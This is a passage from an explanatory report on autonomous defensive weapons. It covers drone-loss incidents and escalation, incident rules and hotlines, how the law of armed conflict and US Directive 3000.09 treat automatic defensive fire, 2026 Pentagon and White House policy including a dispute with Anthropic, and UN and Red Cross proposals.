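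The World (2022) concludes that the incident stopped short of a wider war because the Global Hawk was a drone. Trump's comments make this plausible, but he came within minutes of a strike, so the incident is weak evidence that losing a drone is safe. A different adviser or a lower casualty estimate might have changed the outcome.

In March 2023, two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea. According to the American military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one struck its propeller, and its operators then brought it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The harassment was deliberate, but the collision may have been accidental. The United States protested, released video and kept flying drones in the region. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) notes that Russian pilots also harassed MQ-9s over Syria.

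Other encounters complicate the idea that a crewed loss leads to escalation and a drone loss does not:

| Encounter | Loss | Response |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea shoots down a US reconnaissance plane, 1969 | 31 Americans killed | Large US mobilisation, but no strike |
| Chinese fighter collides with a US EP-3, 2001 | Chinese pilot killed, US crew detained | Negotiation |
| Turkey shoots down a Russian drone, October 2015 | Drone | Russia publicly ignores it |
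| Turkey shoots down a Russian jet, November 2015 | Crewed jet | Russia bombs Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria |
| Iran shoots down a US RQ-4, 2019 | Drone | Cyberattack, after Trump cancels an airstrike |
| Russian fighter hits a US MQ-9, 2023 | Drone | Protest, and more flights |

The two Turkish cases are useful to compare because they involved the same countries and happened only about a month apart. One involved a crew and the other did not, but Russia may also have been less patient the second time. In all six encounters, leaders had hours or days to choose a response, and neither government had much to gain from a war. As far as the public record shows, people also controlled the shot or manoeuvre, so the cases provide little evidence about automatic fire.

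The choice of cases can mislead in both directions. Governments can hide drone losses, so there may be many more quiet incidents than are known. But historians usually treat an incident that helps start a war as part of the war, so a list of "encounters" leaves it out. Leaders may also send drones mainly where they expect little retaliation. Lin-Greenberg replies that states fly them near powerful rivals and over disputed seas. This shows that the missions matter, but it doesn't show that leaders choose them at random.

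Six encounters would be too few to estimate the risk of war reliably, even if they were a fair sample. If each encounter had the same independent chance of leading to war, the absence of war in all six would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 39%. The true figure is probably far lower, but these cases alone aren't enough to establish that.

### Rules, hotlines and admitting a mistake

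The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 that their warships would not simulate attacks on each other and that their navies would meet regularly to discuss incidents. Uncrewed vessels don't fit well into such arrangements. Breaking Defense reports that some current rules require lookouts, which an uncrewed vessel can't have, and that agreements between Washington and Beijing explicitly cover only crewed ships and aircraft.

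Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), worked with the Hoover Institution to test possible new rules for how uncrewed vehicles behave. They used a tabletop game set in a future South China Sea crisis, in which the United States and China both had large uncrewed forces. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt rules even if China refused to or broke them. Shugart argues that the United States would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway, and that having one predictable side is safer than having none. But a rival can exploit predictable behaviour. For example, if a drone boat always gives way, a fishing boat can push it out of a disputed area.

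Useful rules for automatic defences could include a published distance that others should keep from a ship, a radio warning before the ship switches to automatic fire, and a ban on aiming weapon-guidance radars at the other side in peacetime. But a warning also tells an attacker when the crew feels threatened, and it does not protect a pilot who misses it.

Hotlines help governments decide whether to retaliate, which usually takes hours, but they are too slow to stop an exchange that lasts seconds. They also work only if the other side is willing to answer. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke the day after the MQ-9 went down, but a month earlier China's defence minister had declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

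Quickly admitting a mistake can prevent retaliation even after many deaths. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and said its pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one, and the United States did not retaliate. Washington had reasons to accept the apology because it was leaning towards Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War. It might not have accepted the same explanation from an enemy.

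In March 2022, India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, its longtime rival. Nobody was hurt. India took two days to acknowledge the launch, and Pakistan complained about the delay. India first blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan protested but did not strike back.

An apology is more convincing if it comes with something an attacker would be reluctant to do. A government could stand down the battery that fired, let the other side recover survivors, or hand over radar recordings and software logs. Each has drawbacks during a crisis. Standing down the battery leaves a gap in the defence, and an enemy may learn from the logs how to fool the other batteries.

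## Do law and policy allow more autonomy for defence?

The law of armed conflict sets no looser rules for defensive fire. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks in Article 49 as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Firing a ship's gun at an incoming missile is therefore legally an attack, and the gun's crew must follow the same rules as a bomber crew. Those rules allow automatic fire, as does American policy, which also makes defensive weapons easier to approve than others.

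### What the law of attack requires of a defence

Under the rule of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be. The United States, Iran and Israel have not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which sets out these rules, but the rules bind them as customary law.

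A missile in flight is a weapon, so firing at it easily satisfies the rule of distinction. Proportionality still matters because the debris can fall on civilians. If a battery has the same chance of hitting a drone over fields as over a suburb half a minute later, the crew should fire while the drone is over the fields.

Precautions are the hardest of the three to apply to automatic fire. Which precautions are feasible depends on the time available. A crew with 10 seconds can check very little, but the duty also falls on the officer who switched the weapon to automatic, who may have had hours to find out which aircraft were due. The duty still applies when fire is automatic, but much of it must be carried out earlier.

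When forces are unsure, the protocol also requires them to presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not in military use. It sets no numerical threshold for doubt. The cost comparison used earlier for the engagement threshold could justify firing at tracks with only a 10% chance of being hostile. If the other 90% are probably airliners, a commander would find that threshold very hard to defend legally.

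Article 49 covers violence against the adversary, so on the usual reading it excludes mistaken fire at one's own side. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 may have broken orders or safety rules, but they probably did not break the law of attack. The American definition of an unintended engagement covers such a case.

### A lawful war and a lawful shot

Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself, which concerns whether the state may use force at all. The law of attack governs each use of force after that, and it applies equally to both sides. An invader's gunner who shoots down an enemy bomber does not violate it, even though the invasion is illegal, while a defender who knowingly fires at an airliner violates it even if the defender's cause is just.

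Armed forces also use "self-defence" to mean the standing permission for a crew to protect itself without asking headquarters. The Patriot crew relied on this permission in 2003. It is part of the rules of engagement, which are orders and can't authorise what the law forbids.

A person who fires on civilians by honest mistake may not be guilty of a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if the person therefore lacked the intent the crime requires. A captain who sincerely takes an airliner for a bomber has not deliberately attacked civilians. A captain who ignored an obvious way of checking may still be convicted, because some international judges have accepted recklessness as sufficient for certain war crimes, and national courts can punish negligence. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced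 ten members of the armed forces to prison over the shooting down of Flight 752.

A government may owe compensation even if nobody committed a crime. The International Court of Justice held in its 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms that force in self-defence must be objectively necessary. That leaves little room for a sincere mistake about whether an attack is under way, but lawyers still disagree about whether a reasonable mistake can excuse a state. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655 without accepting legal liability, so that case didn't settle the question.

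If a machine selected the target, a court would have to ask what the officer who activated it knew and should have checked, because the machine has no honest belief to examine. If the fault came from small errors by a programmer, a tester and a commander, it may be that none of them had the intent that a war crime requires. Critics call this an accountability gap. The gap is narrower for states, because their responsibility does not generally depend on anyone's criminal intent.

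### What the American directive exempts

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapon systems but exempts several kinds of defence. In both the 2012 version and the 2023 version that replaced it, the main exemption covers supervised weapons for "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

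| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt targets | Any "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| Bases with people in them | Static defence | Static defence, including by a networked weapon located elsewhere |
| Ships and vehicles with people aboard | Defence from on board | Defence from on board or by a networked weapon |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Supervised defence of deployed vehicles and vessels |
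| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses its radio link | Must not select new targets by itself | No separate rule, but a weapon meant to do this counts as autonomous |
| Urgent waiver of senior review | Could not waive the legal review | Contains no such exception, though a separate clause still requires legal reviews |

The 2023 version is broader in most respects. A battery can now be exempt when it defends a base from some distance away, and the directive does not define how far "local" extends. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser still, because it does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. A supervised gun that protects a drone boat from a single slow drone could qualify, even though the attack threatens no one's life.

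Neither version bans weapons that select people as targets, but such weapons fall outside the exemption and so need senior approval. The change from "humans" to "materiel" has a limited effect because materiel means military equipment, including aircraft. A supervised weapon that defends a ship against crewed jets therefore appears to be exempt, even though a correct hit will probably kill the crew.

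An exempt weapon still has to pass legal review and realistic testing, and officials should document why the exemption applies. Commanders may not use it outside the exempt role without specific approval. If a unit took an automatic anti-drone turret from a base and set it to fire at trucks, the turret would need the senior review from which it had been exempt.

That review happens twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The Department of Defense requires them to verify, among other things, that:

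- the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets
- crews have shown in training that they can exercise judgement over its use
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour

A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings of an approved weapon requires a new review.

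The exemption is reasonable in that automatic defences have been in service for decades, usually fire at munitions, and may save a ship from sinking. But many of the recorded accidents also involve weapons of this type. The Patriots that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 were defending troops against missiles, and a supervised battery with that task would probably be exempt today. Ordinary procurement is supposed to catch such risks, yet the Army left known problems with Patriot's automation uncorrected for years. Senior review of the risk to non-targets would be most useful for defences that can shoot down crewed aircraft, but the directive does not require it for them.

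### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require or mention a "human in the loop", which usually means a person who must approve each engagement, although officials and journalists often imply that it requires one. An officer can exercise the required judgement by deciding when to switch a Phalanx gun to automatic, after which the gun selects targets and fires by itself.

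A Pentagon official nevertheless told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to a report carried by NDTV. The second claim can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older automation such as Phalanx, which selects and strikes targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, which a future secretary could change without breaking the directive.

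### What changed in Washington in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how the joint force chooses targets, but did not announce it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and found that a new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in place of systems in which a person starts the action. The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

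The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. The directive still determines who must approve a weapon. The doctrine's chapter on the future does not authorise any, so it is better evidence of where military planners expect to go than of what policy now allows. Its argument from speed is most persuasive for intercepting missiles, but the document covers targeting in general, including strikes that staff have days to prepare.

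On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, which he must then review every year. No new version seems to have been public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The department may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the April doctrine.

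The memorandum gives few instructions on what the update should change. The new directive must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Military AI must also be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervised weapon that fires by itself can meet that definition, so the wording would permit a directive that requires less human approval than armed forces use now, or one that changes almost nothing. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, suggests that the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

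Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, two days after he signed the memorandum on faster approval of counter-drone systems. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that a four-star officer will lead the command and that it will build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operations by 1 October 2027.

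The command needs legislation from Congress, though the planners wrote that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes none. The command's mission statement does not distinguish defence from attack. The published plan does not change the directive's weapons review, but the command will have a strong interest in getting weapons through it quickly.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

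Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has supplied its software to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations against Iran. According to NDTV, the company and the Pentagon fell out because Anthropic insisted that people should make the final decision to use force, and that the technology is not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons".

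The Pentagon also publicly promises a human in the loop, so its position on the second point sounds much like Anthropic's. They differ over who may set the limit. Anthropic wanted to restrict what its product could do. The June memorandum requires the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system on which troops depend. It also orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring read this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, though the memorandum does not name Anthropic.

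Both sides have serious arguments. A supplier that withdrew its software during a war could endanger troops, and voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. But a firm that knows its product's error rates is well placed to judge when the product is unfit for a task, and a promise of human control is less reliable if the department can drop it without telling anyone.

A rule that people make the final decision is hardest to keep in missile defence. If it applied to every weapon, it would forbid Phalanx's automatic mode. Phalanx applies three simple tests to a radar track and needs no general-purpose AI model, so doubts about the reliability of such models are not a reason to switch it off. Its long service also does not show that a model like Claude could safely choose targets. The need for speed justifies some form of automatic fire, but the choice of software has to rest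 on evidence about that software.

### How the UN text and the Red Cross treat defence

The Group of Governmental Experts, which has handled autonomous weapons under the UN convention on conventional weapons, adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The report contains elements for a future instrument but leaves open whether that instrument would be binding. The group's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (2025), makes no exception for defensive weapons in its definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems.

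The July 2026 draft contained a ban on using such weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, and provisions on human judgement, testing and reliability. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft in August and urged states to keep these parts. None of the provisions it describes depends on whether a weapon is attacking or defending. A Phalanx gun in open ocean would comply with the ban on unpredictable effects more easily than an automatic turret beside a busy airport. Human Rights Watch criticised the later removal of the references to predictability and reliability, which was a loss for anyone worried about misidentified aircraft.

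The ICRC wants two further rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police, criminals or armed groups would acquire them. The second rule would limit autonomous weapons to targeting what the ICRC calls "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A bus may be a legitimate target while it carries troops in the morning but not by the afternoon, and an autonomous weapon might not detect the change.

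Neither rule asks whether a weapon is defensive, and the results differ from those under the American directive:

| Weapon and task | US directive of 2023 | ICRC's proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ship's gun firing at missiles | Exempt from senior review | Allowed |
| Supervised turret firing at armed quadcopters that attack a base in large numbers | Exempt from senior review | Unclear if the drones are civilian models |
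| Sentry gun that selects and shoots people at a base | Needs senior review | Banned |
| Harpy hunting military radars | Needs senior review | Allowed |
| Drone hunting propane tanks | Needs senior review | Banned |

In each case the law of attack and the other limits on human control and testing would still apply.

The ICRC's rules would barely affect missile defence, so the need to stop fast missiles is a weak argument against them. They would restrict defences against cheap drones more. A commercial quadcopter is a civilian object until someone attaches a grenade to it, so a turret might have to recognise the grenade as well as the drone. A treaty could solve this by stating that any drone carrying a weapon counts as military by nature, although the turret would then need a camera good enough to detect the weapon.

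The rules would also have prevented few of the accidents investigators have studied. Military aircraft are military objectives by nature, with or without a crew, so Patriot and Aegis could still fire at them automatically and mistake a friendly jet or an airliner for a legitimate target. The ICRC's demand for predictable and well-tested systems addresses that danger more directly than its limits on targets do.

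### Where governments stand

Most governments favour a binding instrument that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 members of the convention. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. More states supported the resolution partly because voting for one commits a government to very little.

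The United States and Russia oppose binding rules. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. The United States argued in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians, partly because a robot under fire has no life to protect, so its commander need not shoot back at once. This argument is fair for a robot alone on a road, but it does not apply to a ship with 300 sailors aboard, which is the usual case for automatic fire.

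Türkiye accepted the September report but recorded reservations. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to human control set no new legal standard and should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. That reading would protect automatic defences. Türkiye also rejected using the text as a step towards a binding treaty.

China has in the past proposed banning only weapons that meet several conditions together, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Operators can switch off a Phalanx gun, so the ban would not cover it. The ban would cover almost no weapon that armed forces want to buy, which is why critics thought the definition too narrow to be useful.

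### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva for five days, finishing early on Saturday 21 November, and gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference president, Julien Thöni, expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

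Anews reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because governments have for the first time agreed to produce an instrument instead of only discussing one, but after two years they could end up with a non-binding political declaration. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

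The convention works by consensus, so a few determined states can block what 163 support. Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be stricter and quicker to agree, but it would not bind states that stayed out, probably including those with the largest arsenals. Its backers reply that a treaty can still create a stigma that makes those states more cautious.

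Supporters of binding rules argue that current law was written for people who decide on one attack at a time, and that governments interpret words such as "feasible" and "appropriate" to suit themselves. A clear ban on targeting people would leave less to interpret. Supporters also want rules in place before armed forces buy the weapons and plan around them, because weapons are much harder to give up once they are in service.

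Opponents of a treaty answer that existing rules already forbid indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, and that a treaty written now could prohibit technology that later proves more accurate than soldiers. Compliance would also be difficult to verify, because a weapon's software settings are hard to see from outside and a crew could change them after an inspection. Governments' voluntary promises have the same problem, so it is more a reason to require records of each engagement than to have no treaty.
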